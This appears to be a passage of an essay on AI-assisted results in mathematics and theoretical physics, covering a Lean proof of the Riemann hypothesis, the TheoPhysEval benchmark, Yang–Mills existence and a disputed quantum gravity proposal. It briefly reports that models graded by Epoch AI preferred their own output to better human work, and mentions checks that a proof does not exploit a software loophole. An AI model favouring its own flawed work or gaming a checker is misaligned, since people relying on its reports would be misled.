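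Still, an object found within the rules can lead people to change them later. In 1956 John Milnor used existing definitions to find the first exotic spheres, in seven dimensions, and his discovery opened a new branch of topology. It is much too early to know whether the four-dimensional exotic spheres will have a similar effect. If they do, the people who build on them may be partly responsible for the transformation.

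### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. It implies that prime numbers never stray far from their expected frequency. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard smooth estimate, then for $x$ of at least 2,657

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The difference is 130, well within the limit of about 550. Before November, nobody could show that the limit holds for every larger $x$.

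Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that by the next day, the organisations behind Lean had announced that the proof passed their checks. These checks also confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software.

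No person had read the whole proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede consider this a fundamental failing because they think a proof should contain ideas that mathematicians can grasp and share, so that anyone can in principle see why the conclusion holds. When a machine certifies a result, people have to take it on trust.

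Understanding is a large part of what mathematicians want, but the proof still has value because it establishes hundreds of results that they had already proved on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. A readable proof can still be wrong. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes a rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, who worked without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

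The proof also didn't stay unread for long. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein directed several models in writing a 265-page explanation, and Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to related hypotheses for whole families of number systems, although that extension depends on three published theorems. Because the method carried over so quickly, it probably contains a general idea and not just an enormous calculation specific to one problem.

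It is still unclear what that idea is, so nobody can yet say whether it combines known techniques or introduces a new framework. Duede distinguishes creative products from creative approaches in mathematics. The Riemann proof is plainly a valuable new product, but its approach needs more study. Alpöge thinks the difficulty of the proof shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If so, the system reached the theorem without supplying the concepts that would make it easy, which favours the ladder view.

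Terence Tao calls finding those concepts and the "right proof" the most valuable part of mathematical work. He describes AI's record at explaining mathematics as mixed, because models dwell on trivial steps and rush past the interesting ones. But the right proof often comes long after the first one, whether a person or a model found the first, so an ugly proof from a model doesn't show that the model could never find a better one.

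Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems will make discoveries in new kinds of mathematics that they can't explain to people. Such discoveries would be hard to recognise, so the researchers suggest measuring how much a discovery compresses, which would not require anyone to understand it first.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

In physics, GPT-6 Astra's first score of nearly 90% on the unpublished research problems was too low. The problems come from TheoPhysEval, a test that Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, began after testing a model on one of his own unpublished results. His group gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra instead flagged mistakes in the human solutions. The physicists checked, found subtle errors and raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of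 the faulty solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

Progress has been fast. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported in February 2025 that models did not solve most of its research-level problems. The two tests contain different problems, but that doesn't fully explain such a large contrast.

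Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe the problems in *TheoPhysEval* as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend an existing result. One problem concerns a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole. A published paper gave its Page time, a milestone in how information leaves a black hole, for a five-dimensional universe. The solver had to adapt the equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra got the problem right. Even without web access, Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems, so it seems to have memorised much of the physics literature.

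This work is all exploratory, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. They write that the problems do not require great originality or the ability to construct new theories.

The problem that Astra missed shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The equation can have at most five terms, with round coefficients between −1,000 and 1,000. It cannot contain derivatives above the first or depend explicitly on time. The intended solution involves a play on the terms of the question, and none of the five models found it. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work from slightly imprecise data and bend a few rules to find the physics behind it.

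The one failure is weak evidence that the top level is missing, even though it came on the only problem that called for bending a rule. The person who set the problem started from the equation, while the solver saw only the curve. Spotting a trick in the wording is also very different from inventing a concept. A whole set of such problems, with fair warning that the usual reading of the question might fail, would be more informative.

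Chandra and colleagues also ask why agents this good at solving problems have not led a breakthrough in theoretical physics. They answer that a calculation with a checkable result comes late in research, after someone has constructed a theory, found a good question to ask about it and turned that question into a calculation. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist switches to a simpler one that is just as interesting. In their experience, agents rarely manage this. When asked for new problems, agents concentrate on details that people find dull. These are, as they say, impressions from working with agents, not measurements.

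### Results at the border with mathematics

AI systems also settled open questions in theoretical physics. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, which describes gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists had used the theory successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that their calculations had a consistent mathematical basis. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. A panel led by the Nobel laureate David Gross confirmed that the Lean version passed its checks, but the panel needed AI to digest the code and admitted that it did not fully understand the proof.

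The Clay Institute's prize problem asks for a proof of existence and of a second property, the mass gap. OpenAI described its result as half of the problem, but critics object that the official description excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI proved. The proof supplied a foundation for a theory that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills had published in 1954, without changing the theory itself. Mathematicians had sketched the route to a proof in the 1980s. According to *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (Steed, 2026), Karch saw the result as tidying up after people who are fussy about mathematics.

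On November 17, Anthropic announced that Claude had solved two problems related to black holes. The first dates back to 1983, when Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that a model universe full of hot gas turns into one containing a black hole at a critical temperature. Physicists could describe the same change using an equivalent theory without gravity, but they couldn't tell from that theory whether the change was sudden or gradual. In 2003, physicists listed the calculations needed to find out, but these were so laborious that nobody finished them. Several copies of Claude worked through each step independently, compared their results and concluded that the change is sudden.

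Claude's solution to the second problem was more inventive. Physicists wanted to know how heavy the lightest black hole could be in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space. Claude found the exact upper limit on that mass and proved that the limit can't be lowered, using a method from the mathematics of packing spheres in higher dimensions. As in the unit-distance proof, the technique came from a different area than the problem. People had clearly posed both black-hole questions in advance, and neither answer directly describes our universe.

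### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues had no AI example of their third category, new mathematical frameworks and principles. The most prominent candidate since then is *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, November 2026), which proposes a quantum version of general relativity. Chandrasekaran developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens.

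The proposal concerns a region of spacetime bounded by two cones of light rays. The time the rays take to travel from near the tip of one cone to the edge where the cones meet serves as a clock. For a single ray, the reading is

$$u_* = \varrho \int_{\epsilon}^{1} e^{\Xi(v)}\, dv$$

where $\varrho$ is the local radius at the edge and $v$ marks the position along the ray, from near the tip ($\epsilon$) to the edge (1). $\Xi$ is never negative and measures how strongly gravitational waves have focused the light. More focusing means a later arrival. Chandrasekaran argues that if the clock reading has an upper limit, the region can have only finitely many independent quantum states. That would help explain why a black hole has a finite entropy.

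Four days after the paper appeared, Mogni (2026) argued in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* that two key steps are not established. One difficulty is that quantum fluctuations never vanish entirely. In a simplified, linear version of the theory, Mogni places $N$ narrow wave packets along a ray and shows that the smallest possible focusing grows at least as fast as $N^2$. Since the clock depends on $e^{\Xi}$, its minimum reading exceeds any given limit once $N$ is large enough, leaving no states below that limit.

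Subtracting the fluctuations, a common remedy in quantum physics, causes the opposite problem, because under certain assumptions infinitely many states then fit below the limit. Mogni says it is an open question whether the full theory avoids both outcomes. Chandrasekaran lists unfinished work of his own, including a rigorous proof about the clock and an explicit calculation of how two gravitons scatter.

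The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) is more dismissive. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, he says the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and compare them with the paper. They found 21 obstacles, of which the paper solves one minor one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim has not checked every detail of their work, but he knows the field well enough to agree with the overall verdict.

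Even if the proposal is right, it would be weak evidence that AI can change the rules of physics. A person chose the problem and led the work, and the method comes from an old programme that converts the quantities of general relativity into quantum ones. Shalyt and colleagues' cell for AI-made frameworks therefore remains empty, at least in physics.

Physicists disagree about how long that will last. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who runs hundreds of agents at once, expects AI to carry out most of the creative steps of research by the summer of 2027, and thinks that a year later people will no longer understand its work. Daniel Harlow of MIT says his own research may be 95% finished by the time he can start calculating.

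### Does progress stop where checking stops?

Nearly all of these discoveries are at the same level, and people could check them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks AI mastered mathematics and programming first because both have reliable internal checks, which AI training needs. Oppenheim notes that physics has nothing like Lean. On this account, the missing theories are missing because there is no reliable way to check them, and models may be no worse at changing rules than at following them.

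The tests favour checkable work. Chandra and colleagues converted their answers to numbers so that a computer could grade them. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, selected so that people can check proposed solutions fairly clearly. *PHYRD* (2026) goes a little further by requiring the solver to work under modified theoretical conditions in 43 of its problems, but the people who write the problems still decide what to modify.

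Having no way to test theories can hold back discovery in two ways. Without a reward signal, a model may never learn to come up with good theories, or it may already produce some that nobody can pick out. Karch leans towards the second explanation for quantum gravity. He says the field is short of experiments, not ideas. Observing quantum effects of gravity directly would take a machine about a million billion times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider. One physicist counted a more than 300-fold increase over two years in papers on unified field theory on Zenodo, an open repository, so a good theory among them would be easy to miss.

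Models don't always need external checks while they work. Astra had no answer key for the physics problems, and the OpenAI model wrote its unit-distance proof in one pass. Checks probably matter more during training and when people decide afterwards which answers to believe.

Much of the work that nobody can check quickly requires no change of rules, which makes it a useful comparison. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

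| | Quick, reliable check | Slow or disputed check |
|---|---|---|
| **Within existing rules** | Very strong: theorems, physics calculations | Weaker: Epoch AI's research tasks |
| **New rules or concepts** | Little evidence so far | No accepted theory from AI |

The top row suggests that checking matters even when the level of creativity stays the same. A model that can disprove an 80-year-old conjecture has trouble improving on its first attempt at ordinary research. This fits Shalyt and colleagues' view that models lack judgement about which ideas are worth the effort. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because Epoch AI's tasks also differ from theorems in length, subject and how much context they require.

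There are also reasons to doubt that checking explains everything. New theories sometimes come with a quick test, as general relativity did with Mercury's orbit, and quantum gravity has tests that need no experiment. Oppenheim asks whether a theory gets a black hole's entropy right by counting its microscopic states, whether it has the symmetry of general relativity, and whether it reduces to general relativity in the classical limit. If a lack of tests were the only obstacle, a model might by now have produced a theory that clearly passes all three.

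That argument has limited force. Experts need a long time to apply Oppenheim's tests, so the tests can't be used to score thousands of attempts the way Lean can. Human physicists have also spent decades on quantum gravity without reaching an agreed theory, so a model could be as creative as any of them and still have no successful theory after one year.

The most useful evidence would come from work that requires new concepts and can be checked quickly. Invented worlds are one source of such work. Mathematics is another, because a good definition can shorten many proofs, and a computer can count the lines. Suppose a library of Lean proofs has one million lines. A model proposes a new concept that takes 20,000 lines to develop, then uses it to rewrite the old proofs in 600,000 lines. The concept saves 380,000 lines overall, and Lean can confirm that every theorem still holds.

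The shortened Riemann proof shows that models can already do part of this, although much of the reduction in length may have come from removing repetition. To separate that effect from the effect of new definitions, researchers could first let a model shorten the library using only existing definitions, then measure how much further its new definitions shorten it. They would also need to check that the new concepts were absent from the model's training text.

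If models that are excellent at proving theorems still found no useful definitions after many attempts, each scored by Lean, the lack of a way to check their attempts could not be the reason. If they found many, it would seem more likely that the lack of new theories in physics comes from the difficulty of checking them. It would still be uncertain whether the same models could invent concepts for physics, where experiments rather than proofs decide which ones are right.
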